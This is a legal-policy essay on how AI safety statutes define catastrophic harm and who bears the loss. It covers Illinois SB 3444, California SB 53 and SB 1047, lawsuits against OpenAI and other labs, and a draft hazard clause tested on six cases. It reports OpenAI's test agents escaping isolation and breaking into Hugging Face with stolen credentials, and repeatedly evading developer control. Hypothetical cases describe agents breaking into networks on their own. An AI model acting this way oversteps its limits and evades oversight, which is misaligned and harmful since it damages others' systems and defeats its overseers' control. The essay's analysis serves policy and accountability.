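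Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, while SB 3444 would have made victims prove intent or recklessness. Anthropic also opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

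Weil's criticism seems right. California already required the largest developers to publish similar documents, which weakens the argument OpenAI could make that the bill rewarded transparency. Illinois would have given up its residents' negligence claims in return for very little.

By 17 April, OpenAI had changed its emphasis. Munis reports that in a statement to Fortune, the company supported transparency and risk reduction, mentioned its work on safety laws in California and New York, and said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. The reported statement did not defend the liability shield.

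The Illinois General Assembly lists no vote on the bill before it returned to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, and BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) still showed it in committee in July. That month, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which imposes duties on developers and does not depend on the shield.

### Two lawsuits under general law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The incident involved two of the behaviours in SB 53's definition, a cyberattack without human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But it killed nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, caused far less than a billion dollars in damage.

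California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither has a threshold for deaths or damage.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight, and then tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable weaknesses. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

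A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. California's Attorney General argues that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. States can use this theory to act before a disaster, but courts disagree about how far it extends beyond traditional examples such as pollution. A California appeal court accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one about opioids. The case against OpenAI may be easier in one respect, because it concerns the company's own testing rather than what customers did with a product.

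The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the practices. According to Boone, OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The claim about other laboratories may help show what precautions were normal in the industry, but it does not fully answer the suit, because a whole industry can be careless.

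Four nonprofits had filed a much broader suit in the same court on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They sued only under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies cannot reliably control their systems, and quotes their executives' warnings about catastrophe. The practices the complaint calls unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

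Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits can use this law only if the practice cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission, but the companies will probably dispute whether these four nonprofits did so. The plaintiffs will also have to persuade a judge to decide a question that legislatures have so far avoided.

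Both cases are at the earliest stage. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and no defendant had filed a response. No ruling in California's case has been reported since.

The nonprofits' suit also shows that a narrow definition in a safety statute gives ordinary uses only limited protection. SB 53 would not stop a developer from releasing a better payroll model, but an order to freeze development would, because it would apply to new models regardless of their use.

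### Who bears the loss

Legislators can protect general assistance from excessive liability in at least five ways. Suppose a security firm uses an AI agent to test one hospital's network with permission. The agent then breaks into a second hospital's network on its own and shuts down that hospital's systems, which costs the hospital $40 million but injures nobody. The table shows how each protection would affect the second hospital's claim against the model's developer.

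| Protection | Effect on the hospital's claim |
|---|---|
| Narrow definition with a savings clause | The safety statute does not count this as a catastrophe, but the hospital can sue under ordinary law |
| Reasonable-care defence | The developer pays if it was careless; otherwise it does not |
| Safe harbour like SB 3444's, with a lower damage threshold | The hospital gets nothing if the developer published its documents and was not reckless |
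| Federal preemption, as in the 2026 draft | State laws specifically on AI development do not apply, but an ordinary negligence claim probably survives |
| Ordinary limits on causation | They give the developer little help, because its own model carried out the break-in |

If the hospital cannot recover from the developer, it may still be able to sue the security firm. Otherwise it bears the loss itself or passes it to an insurer. If the statute includes the savings clause, the narrow definition by itself leaves the hospital no worse off than it was before the statute.

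A reasonable-care defence makes victims bear the cost of accidents that the developer could not reasonably have prevented. Strict liability would move that cost to the developer, which could spread it among its customers through higher prices. Lior's point about dangerous activities supports strict liability for a company that experiments with hacking agents. For ordinary uses such as payroll, strict liability would be excessive because the developer would in effect insure every customer against every mistake. If legislators wanted strict liability for dangerous activities only, they would again need a good definition of them.

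A safe harbour can be much narrower than the one in SB 3444. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, and a developer that chooses this option violates state law if it breaks the federal rule. This spares the developer from filing two reports and does not reduce victims' compensation. A safe harbour that also limits compensation should at least depend on precautions that make the harm less likely, such as independent tests of the agent's isolation, and not just on publishing a document.

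The effects of preemption, where federal law overrides state law, are harder to predict. The draft Great American AI Act would bar state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, but it exempts generally applicable laws, so California's nuisance and unfair-competition claims would probably survive. OpenAI might still argue that a court order about how it tests unreleased models regulates development in practice.

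Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no firm precedent for how broadly to read it. He expects them to look at what a state law does, not just what it is called. The draft would probably override a law that developers could obey only by changing how they train their models, even if that law was presented as regulating the finished product. On this reading, the draft would almost certainly affect Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which has nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks. Victims would lose whatever protection such laws gave them, and the draft's replacement duties mainly concern transparency, incident reports and audits of catastrophic risks.

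Limits on causation best fit the original payroll example, because the developer can argue that the employee's attack was too remote from anything the developer did wrong, however a safety statute defines "catastrophic". If that argument succeeds, the victims would have to sue the attacker, who may have no money. That is hard on them, but they would be in the same position if a human bookkeeper had run the payroll. The main drawback for developers is that courts apply these limits only after somebody has sued, so even an innocent developer may have to pay for a defence.

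For the largest disasters, these rules might not determine who bears most of the loss. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. If an attack does $500 billion of damage and the liable developer has $50 billion in assets and insurance, at least $450 billion of the loss falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government compensates them.

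## A draft clause tested on six cases

If victims or taxpayers would bear most of the loss from a very large disaster, a legislature has good reason to make developers test for the danger before they release a model. The illustrative clause below defines what they must test for. No legislature has proposed it, although most of its parts come from real laws and proposals. A separate threshold for compute or spending would decide which developers must do the testing.

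> 1. A model has a hazardous capability if it could contribute directly to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single acute incident of one of these kinds:
>    - somebody makes or releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
>    - a person or a model carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
>    - a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
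>    - a model causes harm after evading the control of its developer or user.
> 2. An incident is single and acute if the harm comes from one act, or from connected acts by one person, one group or AI agents working together, even if the harm then spreads. Releasing a model is not such an act.
> 3. If the model helps a person, the capability counts only if the harm would be significantly more difficult for a beginner or a professional to cause using only books, the public internet, ordinary software and AI models that the regulator has tested and listed as safe.
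> 4. A contribution is direct if the model carries out the harmful act itself, or gives help that is specific to the weapon or attack, such as instructions, a design or working code.
> 5. The definition excludes information that an ordinary person could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.
> 6. The definition excludes general productivity gains, such as those from payroll, email or scheduling, even if somebody later uses them to cause harm.
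> 7. Damage includes lost business but not falls in share prices.
> 8. The definition expires after three years unless the legislature reviews and renews it.

The main elements have these sources and reasons:

- The closed list follows SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, but also includes cyberattacks that people direct, as SB 1047 did. Developers can design tests for listed dangers but not for everything of "comparable severity".
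- The single-incident rule also comes from SB 53, and the word "acute" from Mowshowitz's proposed amendment to SB 1047. Together they prevent a model from counting as hazardous just because it is popular.
- The baseline adapts Mowshowitz's proposal to compare a model with safe ones. A public list settles which models are safe, so two equally dangerous models cannot excuse each other.
- The requirement of direct contribution, also from Mowshowitz, separates weapon instructions from wages.
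- The exclusion for public information combines the wording of SB 53 with the ordinary-person test in the final SB 1047. It spares developers from having to suppress what any library holds.
- The exclusion for productivity, again from Mowshowitz, assures developers that they need not police their customers' office work.
- The review date extends an idea in SB 53, which requires an annual review of who is covered but not of what counts as catastrophic.

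*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma behind the review date: legislators may entrench ineffective rules by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting. Under SB 53, reviewers are to consider whether a developer can determine its status before training, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can check it. Reviewers of a hazard definition could also use the last two criteria.

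### The six cases

Assume that each model is large enough for both California texts to cover, and that the chemical weapon and the virus could each kill hundreds of people.

| Case | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 53 | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model runs a firm's payroll, and an employee spends the wages on a chemical weapon | Probably not: ordinary software could have paid the wages | No: payroll is not listed conduct | No: the help is not direct |
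| Thousands of unconnected criminals leave AI agents to run phishing scams, which cost victims $1.2 billion in a year | Unclear: autonomous crimes need not be related | No: the scams are not a single incident | No: the criminals and their agents do not work together |
| A model turns scattered virology papers into a working plan for making and releasing a virus | Yes: the attack would be much harder without a covered model | Yes: the help is expert-level, and no public source has a similar plan | Yes: the plan is specific to the weapon and not already public |
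| A defender uses a tool to find and repair flaws in power-grid software, then an attacker uses it to direct a $2 billion attack | Yes: the tool enables an attack on critical infrastructure | No: a person supervises the attack | Yes: attacks that people direct count |
| An unsupervised agent breaks into a cloud provider's network and causes an outage that costs customers $1.2 billion in sales | Probably, unless the attack would have been as easy without a covered model | Unclear: lost sales may not be "property" | Yes: lost business counts |
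| A medical assistant makes thousands of separate errors in a year, each of which seriously injures a patient | Unclear: the total might be of "comparable severity" | No: the errors are neither listed nor a single incident | No: the errors are neither listed nor a single incident |

If a prosecutor added up the phishing thefts under the March text, the developer could reply that criminals ran scams just as well before they had covered models. If the criminals used the model only to write their emails, the prosecutor would have to rely on "comparable severity", as with the medical errors.

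Readers of the bill disagreed about how broadly courts would interpret phrases like "other grave harms", a dispute that a closed list would avoid. In the comments on Mowshowitz's guide to the final bill, one reader argued that a court could easily apply the phrase to cases the bill's supporters had not intended. Another commenter was confident that judges would follow the text, and offered to bet on it.

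The verdicts differ most on the tool that finds software flaws. The supervised attack does not count under SB 53, but the developer might still have to assess the tool, since a model that can do this work under supervision may also be able to do it alone. Under the March text and the illustrative clause, the tool is hazardous once it has the ability, even while only defenders use it. It makes sense to require testing on that basis, but the ability alone would be a poor reason to withdraw the tool.

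The tool would be classified differently if the regulator had already listed an equally good one as safe. The result also depends on what "significantly more difficult" means, which no uplift trial has settled. SB 1047 offered some help with such words. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a new state office would have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. A legislature could ask for similar guidance on "significantly" and "directly", with worked examples.

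The outage raises the question of whether lost income counts as damage. SB 53 counts only "damage to, or loss of, property". Destroyed data could qualify, because property can be intangible, but a day of lost sales fits less easily. The March text refers only to "damage". *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) defines critical infrastructure to include virtual networks whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on, among other things, economic security in the state, so a large cloud provider probably qualifies.

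The March text's baseline causes the same problem here as in the Assembly privacy committee's example of the stabbing robot, because a skilled hacker might have caused the outage without a covered model. The illustrative clause applies the baseline only when a model helps a person, so the developer can't use it as a defence for what the agent did by itself.

### Removing one element at a time

Deleting an element from the clause shows whether that element is needed. In the table below, the middle column gives the effect of the deletion on the six cases, and the last column gives a further effect.

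| Element removed | Change in the six verdicts | Further effect |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | None | An outage of the same size would count even if a maintenance agent caused it by mistake |
| Single acute incident | The phishing scams count | Unrelated attacks on many small utilities would count together |
| Baseline | None | A tool that finds only the flaws that free software also finds could count |
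| Direct contribution | None | Teaching basic laboratory skills to a future weapon builder could count |
| Exclusion for public information | None | Developers would need to test whether repeating a public source makes a harm easier |
| Exclusion for productivity | None | The payroll verdict would depend more on how a court read "directly" |
| Review date | None at first | The list of harms and the baseline could become out of date |

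Only one deletion changes a verdict in the six cases, because several elements overlap. The closed list and the single-incident rule both exclude the medical errors, so a legislature would have to remove both before the errors could count. The direct-contribution requirement, the productivity exclusion and the baseline all protect payroll. Without the first two, only the baseline would protect it, as in March 2024.

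This overlap is useful where a mistake would affect many ordinary users, but it makes the clause longer and gives lawyers more to argue about. The productivity exclusion is the easiest element to drop, because the requirement of direct contribution already rules out nearly all the same cases. Keeping the exclusion would also let the developer of the flaw-finding tool claim that finding flaws is a general gain in programmers' productivity, and a court would have to explain why the exclusion doesn't apply.

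Omitting the exclusion for public information would do less harm than wording it too broadly. If a legislature deleted the exclusion, the baseline would still protect a model that recites an encyclopedia. But if the legislature replaced it with the broader one from June 2024, for information that is "otherwise publicly accessible", the developer in the biology case could argue that every fact in the plan was already public.

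### False alarms, misses and objections

The clause would classify some models as hazardous even though most of their users are harmless. Defenders may use the flaw-finding tool far more often than attackers, and security researchers would object to the classification, as they did to the 2015 export rule on intrusion software. Their objection would be strong if the classification led to a ban, but weaker if users could still get access through a quick verification process. Vaccine researchers could raise the same objection in the biology case, since they may need a very similar laboratory plan.

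Developers of open-weight models would probably object to the baseline. Under the clause, Reflection AI could compare its Beam model with other open models only if the regulator had tested them and listed them as safe. If the regulator tested models slowly, new models would look more hazardous than they are, but including untested models in the baseline would let it rise with each release.

The clause also misses harms that many people would want a law to cover, such as the $1.2 billion in phishing losses and the thousands of injured patients. Those harms need separate rules on fraud and medical products. The clause does count fraud on that scale if one gang's unsupervised agents commit it as a connected campaign, whereas SB 53 may not.

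Biosecurity specialists would raise a more troubling objection, that the clause does not count an agent's ability to manage a secret weapons laboratory. It leaves this ability out because tests before release cannot distinguish it from the ability to manage a legitimate laboratory. If nobody notices the secret laboratory while the agent is running it, the law on capabilities will not have helped prevent the attack.

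A closed list can also miss a danger that nobody has thought of, and the next review could be three years away. Supporters of SB 1047's "comparable severity" category would object to that. Legislators could instead name the dangerous technology itself. On the first day of their 2027–28 session, California legislators introduced 21 AI-related measures, one of which would add certain AI agents to the definition of "weapons of mass destruction", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). That could avoid arguments about numbers of victims, but legislators would still have to distinguish those agents from agents with ordinary uses, such as running payrolls.

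The objection with the most support in California concerns incidents that fall below the reporting threshold. The state said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met the threshold. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

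The illustrative clause would miss the Hugging Face attack too if a legislature used it to decide which incidents developers must report, but it could still apply to the models involved. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems at the company and attacked foreign government databases holding health information. Models with those skills might be able to do a billion dollars of damage even if they have not yet done so. The clause covers what a model could do, so the developer would have to test for that ability without waiting for a larger attack.

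AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would require developers to report incidents like those of the past summer within 24 hours. It would also lower SB 53's casualty threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. A low threshold makes sense for reporting, because a report takes little effort and may reveal a problem early. The same threshold would have a much wider effect in the illustrative clause. Any model that could help someone seriously injure one person with a chemical weapon might count as hazardous. Each medical error would also meet the threshold by itself, so only the closed list would exclude it.

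A broad reporting rule can also fail if developers don't know what it covers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the EU's duty to report depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems in May 2026, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

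The March text of SB 1047 handled this better by defining a reportable incident separately from a hazardous capability. If a covered model autonomously engaged in a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, that counted as an incident, regardless of the number of victims or amount of damage. The text required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. That definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, and a legislature could add it to the illustrative clause without classifying any more models as hazardous.
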